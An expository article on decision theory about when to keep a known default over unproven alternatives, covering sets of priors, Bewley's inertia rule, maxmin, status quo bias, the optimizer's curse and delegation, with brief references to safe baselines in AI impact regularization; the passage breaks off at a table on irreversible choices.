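# Keeping a safe default when alternatives are unproven, and when to trust a delegate

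## The choice between a known default and an unproven alternative

Decision theory studies how people, organisations and machines should choose when the result depends on facts they do not yet know. In one recurring problem, the decision maker knows the value of a default option and has alternatives that may be better, perhaps much better, but she cannot show that they are. A doctor faces this problem when choosing between an established drug and a newer one with a limited record, as does a firm choosing between its present supplier and a cheaper one it has never dealt with. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules often conflict. If the decision maker can delegate the choice to someone better informed, she must also decide whether to trust that person's competence and aims.

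### Options, states and utilities

Suppose a decision maker must choose between a default that yields 40 for certain and an alternative that yields 100 if the world is in a good state and 0 if it is in a bad one. The decision maker knows only that the probability of the good state is between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Option | Good state | Bad state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 40 | 40 |
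| Alternative | 100 | 0 | between 30 and 70 |

The rows are options, the things she can choose. The two states are ways the world might be, over which she has no control. Each number under a state is a utility, a measure of how good the outcome is by her own lights. The usual way to combine these ingredients, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that produces it, and add up the results:

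EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Here f is an option, s runs over the states, f(s) is the outcome of f in state s, and EU is expected utility. If p is the chance of the good state, the alternative has an expected utility of 100p, and the default has an expected utility of 40 for any p. Under orthodox theory, one should choose the option with the higher expected utility.

Unlike sums of money, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured them with lotteries. If the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 100, the utility of an outcome in between is the percentage chance of the best outcome that makes a lottery between the two exactly as good as that outcome. A default worth 40 is therefore exactly as good to the decision maker as a 0.4 chance of 100 and a 0.6 chance of 0, which makes 0.4 the break-even chance in the example.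 The 40 already includes any ordinary dislike of gambling, since a more timid person would have required a higher chance of the best outcome before giving up the default, and so would have assigned the default a higher utility. A case for extra caution needs another basis, and the obvious candidate is that the decision maker does not know p.

### One prior or many

A prior is the probability distribution someone holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. A roulette player can work one out from the wheel, but in most choices the probabilities are not known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, formalized the distinction by replacing the single distribution with a set of distributions.

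For example, suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. A set of priors contains a distribution for every value the decision maker considers plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

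In the example with the default, the committee has a member for every value of p from 0.3 to 0.7, so their expected utilities for the alternative range from 30 to 70. Members with p above 0.4 rank the alternative higher, and members with p below 0.4 rank the default higher. The decision maker then has no preference between the two, which is different from being indifferent, because any small bonus would sway an indifferent person. If the alternative's utility in the good state were 101 instead of 100, the range would run from 30.3 to 70.7, and the committee would still be split.

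Not knowing how likely an alternative is to succeed is not enough reason to set the probability at 0.5. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the best-known foundation for expected utility under uncertainty, did hold that a consistent person acts as if she had a single prior. But Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that Savage meant the theory for a "small world", in which the decision maker can think through in advance everything she might learn and adjust her snap judgements until they are consistent. Later writers tend to omit this restriction. On Binmore's reading, the prior comes from that work, and in a large world she may never finish it. The midpoint also has no special authority. It rests on the old principle of giving equal probabilities to states when there is no reason to favour one, and Binmore objects that the principle treats the list of states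 as beyond revision.

He also doubts that an unfinished adjustment would leave behind anything as well defined as a set of priors. That doubt applies to the numbers above, because somebody had to judge that 0.3 was plausible and 0.29 was not. An argument that depends on the ends of the interval is only as reliable as that judgement.

### Three meanings of "default"

In the table, the default is what the decision maker already has. It is also the option without a bad outcome, and the one she ends up with if she never makes up her mind. Outside such neat examples these properties can belong to different options:

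- The status quo is the option or plan already in force. Bewley uses the idea in this sense: to reject a new option is to carry on with previous plans.
- The safest option is the one whose worst outcome is least bad.
- The fallback is whatever happens if deliberation ends without a result.

The status quo, the safest option and the fallback can all differ. For a car on a motorway, the status quo is to keep driving towards the city at the present speed. The safest option may be to slow down and leave at the next exit. The fallback, if whoever is in control reaches no decision and does nothing, is probably a crash. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use highway driving to make this point about AI systems in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They discuss methods that penalise a system for changing the world relative to some baseline, usually inaction.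 Inaction is harmless for a cleaning robot, but they regard the design of a safe baseline as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

People seem to favour defaults more because they require no action than because they preserve the status quo. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, told subjects about Frank, whose investment manager proposed to switch his shares. Frank did not object, and the switch cost him $1,200. Henry, in the same position, objected, kept his old shares and missed a gain of $1,200. Most subjects expected Henry to feel worse, although he had preserved the status quo. In a second experiment, with fifty subjects, the researchers varied separately which option was the status quo and which required action. When changing which option required action altered a subject's choice, the choices favoured inaction 72% of the time. When changing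 the status quo altered it, they favoured the status quo 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. A modest preference for the status quo, at 62%, did appear where doing nothing was impossible. The cases were hypothetical and the samples small, but the results suggest that a default may feel safe only because it requires no action.

A laboratory default can also disappear once a subject declines it. In *Choosing to search* (Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, 2025), subjects could take a sure 14 units or search through ten options. The options' values came from a distribution with a mean of 20, and subjects could learn each value only by counting symbols on a screen. Those who declined the 14 lost it, and they got nothing if they then failed to choose an option within 120 seconds. Subjects declined the default in about 81.5% of the problems. In the running example, by contrast, the 40 stays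 on offer until the decision maker takes the alternative.

A default of "doing nothing" must specify when the inaction begins. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes the state in which an agent started, the world in which it never acted, and the world in which it stops acting from now on. These three baselines differ in an example discussed by Lindner and colleagues, in which an agent is supposed to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. In the starting state, the vase is whole and on the belt. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have fallen off. If the agent has already lifted the vase clear and now stops acting, the vase is safe.

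Someone has to choose the default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) formally defines what it means for an action to cause harm, and the user of the definition supplies the default action for comparison, much as a medical researcher picks the treatment to compare with a new one. The definition includes no guidance on choosing the default, which can itself be harmful.

The value of a known default may also be uncertain. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys an AI agent, and counts anything lower as detrimental. This baseline is an expected value, averaged over the designer's uncertainty about how the world would develop and over preferences the designer has not yet managed to spell out.

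When the default is uncertain, the two options have to be compared one prior at a time, because the same unknown chance affects both. Suppose the default gave a utility of 50 in the good state and 20 in the bad one, instead of a flat 40. Its expected utility would be 20 + 30p, which rises from 29 to 41 as p goes from 0.3 to 0.7. The alternative is better under every prior in that range, even though its expected utilities, which run from 30 to 70, overlap with the default's. It leads by 30 to 29 at p = 0.3, and its lead grows as p rises.

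### Three standards of verification

A decision maker who wants to verify the alternative before leaving the default must first decide what would count as verification. One standard is that the alternative have higher expected utility under every plausible prior. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, link this agreement across priors to the ability to convince others. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can persuade any reasonable person that it is right given her utilities. They call it subjectively rational if nobody can persuade her that it is wrong, which is a much easier standard to meet.

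High statistical confidence relies on data instead. The decision maker observes how often the good state occurs and asks whether that record would be surprising if the alternative were no better than the default. In the example, she would try to reject the hypothesis that p is 0.4 or less. If the alternative is no better, a test at the 5% level would lead her to conclude that it is better at most 5% of the time. This standard needs repeated observations, which a choice that arises only once may not provide.

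These two standards can give completely different results. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn with two balls, one white and the other either white or red. Someone starts with no opinion about the second ball, and her set of priors contains every possible probability that it is white. She draws one ball at a time and puts it back. After twenty white draws in a row, a statistician would be very confident that the second ball is white, since the chance of such a run with a red ball in the urn is about one in a million. Yet her set of probabilities is the same as before. Each probability in the set has risen, but some began so close to zero that the set still covers the whole range.

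Calling the alternative provably better requires a derivation from stated premises. Often the agent lacks the reasoning rather than the evidence. The same textbook gives the example of an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. Saying "181 and 457" would win the money, and the answer follows from arithmetic everyone accepts, but hardly anyone could find it in time. The ideal agent of standard theory would not have this problem, because she is certain of every logical consequence of her evidence. For anyone with limited time, an option can be better, and this can even follow from what she knows, without her having a proof of it. In the running example, it is trivial to prove that the alternative has the higher expected utility if p is above 0.4, but the agent cannot derive that p is above 0.4.

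An alternative that fails any of these standards is unverified, but it has not been shown to be worse. Gilboa and colleagues compare the situation to a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In many cases neither guilt nor innocence can be proved, and the court defaults to "not guilty." Civil courts have no such obvious default and must decide on weaker grounds. The law treats a defendant who has not been proved guilty like one who has been proved innocent, but Gilboa and colleagues say science should not treat an unproven claim as if it had been disproved.

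### The delegate, and why the rules conflict

A principal may hand the decision to a delegate. In the example, the delegate can observe the state, and the observation is correct with probability q in either state. At q = 1 the delegate always knows the state, and at q = 0.5 the observation is no better than a coin toss. If the delegate takes the alternative on seeing the good state and keeps the default on seeing the bad one, a correct observation yields 100 in the good state and 40 in the bad one. A mistaken observation yields 40 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The number q measures only competence. The delegate may have different aims from the principal, and the principal may not know q. She may also not totally trust the delegate. Total trust means that if she learns that the delegate's estimate of any quantity is at least t, her own estimate becomes at least t as well.

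Even without the delegate, the rules conflict over this case, because the range from 30 to 70 includes 40. If the whole range lay on one side of 40, every rule that compares expected utilities would pick the same option. Since it does not, each rule needs further information, which differs from rule to rule. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, applies six criteria to one small numerical problem to show such differences. The inertia rule, which keeps the default unless every prior favours leaving it, uses the whole set of priors. Maximising expected utility requires a single value of p, so the answer depends on how the decision maker arrives at one. Rules that minimise regret, the gap between the result she gets and the best she could have got in that state, start from the differences within each column of the table and can work without probabilities.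 A statistical test requires a record of past trials, which the example does not include. A demand for proof depends on which premises she may assume about p.

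## Keeping the default unless every plausible probability favours leaving it

Bewley developed the theory behind the inertia rule in a 1986 discussion paper, published in 2002. He had been trying to explain why wages are rigid and why firms lay people off. He was also puzzled that people seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks, even though they often disagree about joint decisions. Under standard theory, two people with the same goals and information who choose differently must have different priors, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Sets of priors would explain why they seldom do, because two people who each have a set will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

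### Options that she cannot rank

Savage's theory includes the axiom of completeness, under which a person comparing any two options either prefers one or regards them as equally good. Bewley dropped this axiom and kept the others, in the form given by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann. Preferences must still be transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. An option that gives more utility in some state, and no less in any other, must be better. Mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions, for instance by tossing a coin, must not change which of the two the person prefers. The remaining axioms deal with continuity, conditional preferences and events whose probability the person knows.

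From these axioms Bewley proved his Theorem 1. There is a closed, convex set Π of probability distributions over the states such that

x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", and E_π[x] is the expected utility of x under the distribution π. The full theorem also covers preferences conditional on any event. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so a person who finds 0.3 and 0.7 plausible must also find every probability in between plausible. If Π has only one member, her preferences are complete and she maximises expected utility.

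The proof depends on the mixing axiom, which implies that only the difference between two options in each state matters. In the running example, switching from the default to the alternative gains 60 in the good state and loses 40 in the bad one. The expected gain is 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 40, which rises from −10 to 30 as p rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Since the gain is negative for some of these values of p and positive for others, she prefers neither option.

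These preferences don't settle the choice, so Bewley added a separate assumption, called inertia, that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers something else. Under the least favourable prior, the alternative is worth 30, less than the default's 40, so she keeps the default. She would switch only if the alternative paid more than about 133 in the good state, or if new evidence raised the lowest plausible probability of that state above 0.4.

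Inertia means she tends to keep whichever option she starts with. If she had the alternative, she would give it up only for a sure utility above 70, its value under the most favourable prior. If she had a sure utility instead, she would exchange it for the alternative only if that utility were below 30. Between 30 and 70, she would keep whichever she had. Bewley expected a similar gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell insurance against events whose chances are hard to judge, and thought it might explain why many such markets do not exist.

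### Three versions of inertia

Bewley held that rationality permits this behaviour but does not require it. "Inertia is an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", he wrote, adding that choosing something incomparable to the starting point would be equally rational. He counts people as rational if they do the best they can, using reason and the information they have, to further their own interests. A person whose preferences do not rank two options meets that definition whichever she chooses. In Bewley's view, then, someone who gambles on the alternative in the running example makes no mistake, and anyone who wants to forbid the gamble needs a further reason.

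The assumption also requires a status quo, which is hard to identify in standard theory, where a person chooses a plan for her whole life at the outset. Bewley gave three accounts of the status quo.

In the first, new options come as surprises, meaning she had given their appearance a probability of zero. The status quo is whatever she was planning to do, and she changes her plan only if the new one is better under every prior.

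In the second, she foresees that new options will arrive at later dates, and she can always decline to use them. Her plan has what Bewley calls the inertia property if it uses a new option only when using it is better under every prior than declining it. He proved that she can find a plan that has this property and is also undominated, meaning that no other plan is better under every prior. The proof assumes that the results of options arriving at different dates are independent of one another. Without a condition like this, there may be no undominated plan with the inertia property.

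The third version, which Bewley recommends for applications, assumes that nobody can plan for everything. More computing power would not help, he says, because "the limiting factor is imagination". The decision maker makes approximate plans and ignores any option she had not planned for unless it is an improvement, judged at the moment she notices it.

One of Bewley's own examples shows that this version can lead someone to follow a worse plan than she could have chosen. Someone with logarithmic utility will later earn either 3 or 5, puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3, and must decide how much to borrow now. If she ignores the possibility of being offered insurance against the lower income, borrowing 2 is an undominated plan. If the offer then comes, buying the insurance is not better under every prior, so she declines it. But if she had considered the insurance at the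 start, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if it became available, which would have been better under every prior, however small the chance of an offer.

### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 maxmin rule also uses a set of priors, but it keeps completeness and weakens the mixing axiom. The decision maker values each option at its lowest expected utility over the set and chooses the option with the highest value. In the running example, the default is worth 40 and the alternative 30, so she keeps the default, as she would under inertia.

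A maxmin chooser picks the default because it is certain, whatever she starts with. If she already had the alternative, she would swap it for a sure 40, whereas under inertia she would keep it. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, describes an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave subjects a bet and then let them exchange it for another. Subjects tended to keep the bet they had, even when its odds were unknown and the other bet's odds were known. This fits inertia better than maxmin, though it would also fit a simple attachment to what one already has.

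Suppose a second alternative yields 0 in the good state and 100 in the bad one. Its expected utility also runs from 30 to 70, so under inertia she would refuse either alternative and keep a default worth 40. But she would accept a fair coin toss between the two, because its expected utility is 50 in each state, which beats 40 under every prior. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, uses a diagram to make the general point that a mixture of two options can be better than the status quo even when neither option is.

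A maxmin chooser would also accept the coin toss, since its lowest expected utility is 50. The rules diverge once the coin has landed, if the chooser can still go back to the 40. A maxmin chooser who looked only at her current options would go back, because either alternative is worth only 30 at worst. A chooser following inertia would follow the coin, because that is now her plan and the 40 is not better under every prior.

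### Working back from status quo bias

Bewley began with incomplete preferences and added inertia. Other economists have started instead with a person who favours whatever she already has, and asked what would produce such choices. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok did this in 2005 for choices in general. In their model, as Ortoleva describes it, the person abandons the status quo only for an option that is better by each of several measures of utility.

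Ortoleva obtained a similar result for choices under uncertainty, with several priors in place of several utilities. He started from a person's preferences under each possible status quo and her preferences without one. His main axiom is that if she prefers x to y when x is not the status quo, she strictly prefers x when it is. Another axiom is that a status quo worse than both x and y does not affect how she ranks them. Together with suitable conditions on continuity, monotonicity and independence, these axioms imply that she acts as if she had a set of priors and left the status quo only for something better under all of them.

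Ortoleva's model also covers how to choose among several options that all beat the status quo, which Bewley left open. In one version, the decision-maker uses a single prior from the interior of the set, and she uses the same prior when she has no status quo. Suppose that prior is p = 0.5 in the running example. With no status quo, she would choose the alternative, which is worth 50, over the 40. If she already had the 40, she would turn the alternative down, because the pessimistic priors would then affect her choice too.

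These results describe behaviour but cannot show that it is sensible. A person who simply dislikes change may satisfy the axioms, and her choices will then look the same as those of someone who has checked every plausible prior.

Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, relaxes the demand for an improvement under every prior. His decision maker has a leading prior, which she thinks is right, and a set M of others that she cannot rule out. She first discards any option that falls too far below the default under one of these. An option f survives only if

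E_q[f] ≥ k(q) · E_q[d] for every q in M

where d is the default and k(q), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the default's expected utility that she insists on keeping if q turns out to be right. From the survivors she picks the option with the highest expected utility under her leading prior. With a leading prior of 0.5, she would like to take the alternative, which is worth 50, but it is worth only 30 at q = 0.3. If k is the same for every prior, she takes the alternative when k is 0.75 or less and keeps the default when k is higher. Setting k to 0 gives ordinary expected utility, and setting it to 1 comes close to the inertia rule.

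The rule depends on where the utility scale starts, because it measures the shortfall as a percentage. Adding 100 to every utility in the example doesn't change her preferences, but the comparison at q = 0.3 becomes one between 130 and 140. The shortfall drops from 25% to about 7%, so a person with k = 0.9 would accept an alternative that she previously discarded. The rule therefore makes sense only where utility has a meaningful zero, as it might if it measured wealth.

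In *Rational Status Quo*, Gilboa and Wang (2018) base inertia on evidence. Their decision maker has several theories, one of which is that her current choice is the best. Each theory assigns a probability to every type of case she might see. She keeps her current choice as long as the theory favouring it makes the cases she has seen at least as likely as any rival theory does.

Suppose that in the running example this theory puts the chance of the good state at 0.3 and its only rival puts it at 0.7. In the simplest version of the model, she leaves the default as soon as she has seen the good state more often than the bad one. In a more general version, she can require the rival theory to make the record more than, say, ten times as likely as the first theory does, and she then leaves once good states are ahead by three. Gilboa and Wang stress that observation could refute the model. It predicts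 that if some new evidence makes a person leave the default, more evidence of the same type will never bring her back.

On this account, the default can be evidence. An employee who accepts the standard pension contribution may reasonably suppose that most of her colleagues chose it. Gilboa and Wang add that this inference fails if her colleagues did not think about the choice either.

### Money pumps and forgone gains

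An old objection to incomplete preferences is that if a person may choose either way between options she cannot rank, a trader could repeatedly take a little from her through a series of swaps. Starting with the sure 40, she might swap it for the alternative, since she cannot rank the two. She might then swap the alternative for a sure 39, since she cannot rank those either. She now has 1 less in every state than when she started, and the trader can repeat the process.

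Bewley replies that inertia prevents this. She accepts an exchange only if it is better, under every prior, than what she already has, so a series of exchanges cannot leave her worse off than when she started. If she foresees the offers, choosing an undominated plan also protects her, because a plan that turns a sure 40 into a sure 39 is worse under every prior than keeping the 40.

Someone who follows the inertia rule can still miss a sure gain. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who learns that she will be offered two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other. Her opinion of H will not change between the offers, and she values money linearly. Elga uses a probability range of 10% to 80% for H, but a range of 30% to 70% works equally well.

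| Choice | H true | H false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A alone | −10 | 15 | between −2.5 and 7.5 |
| Bet B alone | 15 | −10 | between −2.5 and 7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her default is not to bet. Each bet alone has an expected loss under some plausible prior, so she refuses each under the inertia rule, even though the two together would have paid 5 whatever happened. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single prior would take A if she put the chance of H below 0.6 and B if she put it above 0.4, so she would always take at least one.

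Elga says that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both, since someone confident of H may do better with B alone. He concludes that such a person always has exact probabilities. He admits that he has no further argument for the premise, and asks the reader to imagine someone who cares only about money, knows both bets will be offered and turns down both.

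Elga considers several ways to keep a range of probabilities without refusing both bets. The bettor could bet as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range. But Elga argues that if her evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is also too thin to support an exact price for a bet. Alternatively, her range could narrow as she acts. Refusing A makes sense only if the chance of H is at least 0.6, so after refusing it she would keep only the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.7 and then accept B. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, a person who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain.

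She could also plan over the whole sequence, in which case she may refuse A as long as she plans to accept B and then does so. Elga objects that for Sally, who cares only about money, the possible gains and losses from B are the same whether or not she has already refused A. He argues that if she may refuse B when nobody has offered her A, she may also refuse it after refusing A. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the proposal that each refusal is permissible but the sequence of two is not. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, defend keeping to plans, arguing that people who do so are better at satisfying their desires.

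Another reply is that a maxmin chooser who looks ahead escapes Elga's argument, as Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. If she has accepted A, she will accept B, because the two together guarantee her 5, whereas A alone is worth −2.5 at worst. If she has refused A, she will refuse B, because B is worth −2.5 at worst and refusing it is worth 0. Her first decision is therefore between 5 and 0, so she accepts A. But Elga notes that a maxmin chooser will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

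Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proved that a maxmin chooser never refuses both bets if she is certain of her own future rationality and beliefs. He also showed that more permissive rules allow her to refuse both even with this certainty, including the rule that permits any option unless another option beats it under every prior. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains that this is because a permissive rule does not settle what she will do about B, so she cannot take it into account when deciding about A. Mahtani then argues that anyone with imprecise probabilities will bet unpredictably, which would undermine the maxmin reply as well.

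The inertia rule settles what she will do, but foresight does not help her if she applies the rule one bet at a time. Suppose she accepts A and is then offered B. Adding B would give her a sure 5, but A alone is worth 7.5 if the chance of H is 0.3, so adding B is not better under every prior and she refuses it. She can foresee that accepting A would leave her with A alone, which is not better than nothing under every prior. She therefore refuses both bets, even though she knows that together they would give her a sure 5. No undominated plan has the inertia property in this case. Bewley's proof that such a plan exists needed independent results, and here both bets depend on H.

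Bewley's decision maker can still collect the 5, because Bewley also requires her to follow an undominated plan. Refusing both bets is worse under every prior than accepting both, so she cannot plan to refuse both. If she plans to accept both, and that plan counts as her status quo, as it does in Bewley's first version, inertia helps her carry it out, because dropping B would depart from the plan and is not better under every prior. She forgoes the gain only if the two bets come as separate surprises, because she then never gets to consider them together.

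Elga would answer that a plan cannot matter to someone who cares only about money. But anyone who accepts this has a reason to reject the inertia rule even without the two bets. Under the rule, two people with the same beliefs, aims and options may have to choose differently because they started with different defaults.

### Telling inertia from status quo bias

People also stick with defaults for reasons that have nothing to do with uncertain probabilities. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires about hypothetical decisions to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One version of each question presented the options neutrally, and the other versions presented one as the status quo. In one question, the subject had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among four investments. In the status quo versions, the great-uncle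 had already put much of the money into one of the four, and the taxes and fees for changing it were insignificant. No subject saw two versions of the same question.

The questionnaire included six questions with four options each. According to *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021), subjects chose 14 of the 24 options significantly more often as the status quo than as alternatives to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of the effect with an imaginary election. An incumbent would beat an otherwise evenly matched challenger by 59% to 41%. In an otherwise even race among four candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% of the vote instead of 25%.

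The inertia rule does not easily explain the bias in the investment question, because the question stated the probabilities. One share, for instance, had a 0.5 chance of rising 30%, a 0.2 chance of staying the same and a 0.3 chance of falling 20%. A subject who accepted these figures had only one prior for that share, so uncertainty about its prospects could not justify staying put. When Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions online, with 311 participants in a first round and 316 in a second, they still found a bias in this one, but a stronger bias in the questions about a road-safety budget and about job offers from colleges.

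They found little or no bias in a question about the colour of a new car, where changing the colour costs almost nothing and the result is certain. This would make sense if uncertainty caused much of the bias, but the 1988 experiments did find a clear bias in the colour question.

A person who follows the inertia rule can name the priors that make her keep the default. In the running example, these are the values of p up to 0.4. If evidence rules them out, she leaves the default, whereas someone who merely favours the status quo may still keep it.

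Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check in their 2006 article *The Reversal Test*. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, she should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If she cannot, she may well be showing status quo bias. Their main example is human intelligence, since many people who object to raising it would also object to lowering it. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good explanations, such as the cost or risk of making the change.

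They also describe a stronger version. Suppose a pollutant threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and people adopt a treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Later the pollutant disappears, so intelligence will rise unless people undo the treatment. Anyone who would not undo it has a reason to think the treatment would have been good even without the pollutant.

Someone who follows the inertia rule shows the same pattern. She will not exchange the sure 40 for the alternative, and if she had the alternative, she would not exchange it for the 40. Her defence is that she said only that she could not rank the two options, not that either exchange would make things worse. This is a fair answer to the reversal test, but it means she cannot treat her refusal as evidence that the default is better. And if somebody else replaced her default with the alternative, she could not complain that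 she had been left with an option she liked less.

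## Acting on beliefs about what the alternatives are worth

Unlike someone who follows the inertia rule, a Bayesian gives the default no special status. She has a single prior, updates it as evidence arrives, and chooses whichever option then has the highest expected utility. A lack of proof counts against an alternative only if it lowers her estimate of what the alternative is worth.

In the running example, the alternative is worth 100p, so she needs only the average of p under her prior. If she is certain that p is 0.5, or thinks it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the alternative's expected value is 50. That is more than the default's 40, so she leaves the default. She would keep it only if her average were below 0.4.

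Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, defend this attitude with the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. Past data suggest that the downtown bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the crosstown bus on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician has to take one of the buses, and so should take the downtown one. Uncertainty about the figures is a reason to collect more data for the next trip, but it doesn't affect which bus to take today.

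Expected utility can still favour a default over an alternative that looks better. The estimate of the alternative's value may be noisy, or it may be the highest of many estimates, or adopting the alternative now may rule out a better choice later.

### Discounting a noisy estimate

Suppose the decision maker has an estimate x of the alternative's value, perhaps from a small trial or a consultant's report. Before seeing it, she had a normal prior for that value, with mean m and variance T. The estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error, which is zero on average and has variance S. By Bayes' rule, her new expected value for the alternative is

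m + (x − m) · T / (T + S)

This lies between m and x. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate back towards the prior mean, and it pulls harder when the error variance is large. She leaves a default worth d only if the adjusted value is above d, which means

x > m + (d − m)(T + S) / T

Suppose alternatives of this type are worth 20 on average, the default is worth 40, and T and S are both 100. The adjusted value is then halfway between 20 and the estimate. An estimate of 50 is higher than the default's value, but it adjusts to 35, so she keeps the default. She needs an estimate above 60 to switch. If the error variance were 300, she would need an estimate above 100, and if the estimate were exact, she would switch for anything above 40.

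Shrinkage favours the default only when the prior mean is below the default's value. With a prior mean of 50, the threshold falls to 30, and she would leave the default even for an alternative with an estimate of 35. The case for the default therefore depends on whether she has reason to expect alternatives to be worse than what she has. Sometimes she does. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes companies that test new versions of a product against a "champion" already in use. After many rounds of testing and improvement, the champion is hard to beat, and most challengers probably make no difference. This reason doesn't apply to a default that nobody has ever compared with anything.

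### The best of many estimates

The danger grows when she picks the alternative with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Their simplest examples use options that are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors in the estimates. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. If a default is worth 40, and ten alternatives are each worth 35 but have estimates with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 50. Someone who takes that estimate at face value will expect to gain 10 by leaving the default, but will lose 5.

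Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the curse does not depend on these special assumptions. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error is zero on average, so the chosen option's average error cannot be negative.

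The curse weakens when the options differ a lot, since the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces their original figures for three unequal options, which came from a faulty simulation. When each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share errors. If every estimate for an oilfield relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers them all together and gives none an advantage. It can still distort the comparison with a default whose value does not depend on that guess.

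Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate and then choose the option with the highest adjusted value. If the prior is right, the adjusted value of the chosen option is correct on average. With a fixed prior and independent errors, the threshold does not rise with the number of alternatives. In the example above, it stays at 60 whether she looks at one alternative or ten, because the adjustment already allows for the luck that a high estimate is likely to contain.

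More alternatives do help her work out the prior. In a hierarchical model, she estimates the mean and variance of the alternatives' true values from the estimates themselves. If ten estimates scatter around 35 and vary no more than she would expect from their errors, she can infer that the alternatives hardly differ, and shrink even the highest estimate almost all the way to 35. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, a statistician recalls that he and his co-authors published much the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler.

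Other corrections don't require a prior, but Berman and colleagues found in simulations that none of them is best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimates work well for someone who only wants to pick the best treatment, because the size of the winner's lead does not affect which treatment won. Someone deciding whether to replace a default needs to know how large the improvement is. Correcting the bias helps with that, but it can also make the estimate too variable to show whether the winner beats the default.

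### Waiting before an irreversible choice

In the single-period example, only the average of p mattered. If the decision maker will learn more later, she may keep the default for now even though the alternative has the higher expected utility. Suppose the choice affects two periods, the state is the same in both, and she learns the state after the first period. The chance of the good state is 0.5, and total utility is the sum of the utilities in the two periods.

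| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default throughout | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Adopt now, irreversibly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Wait, then choose | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Adopt now, reversibly | 50 | 70 | 120 |

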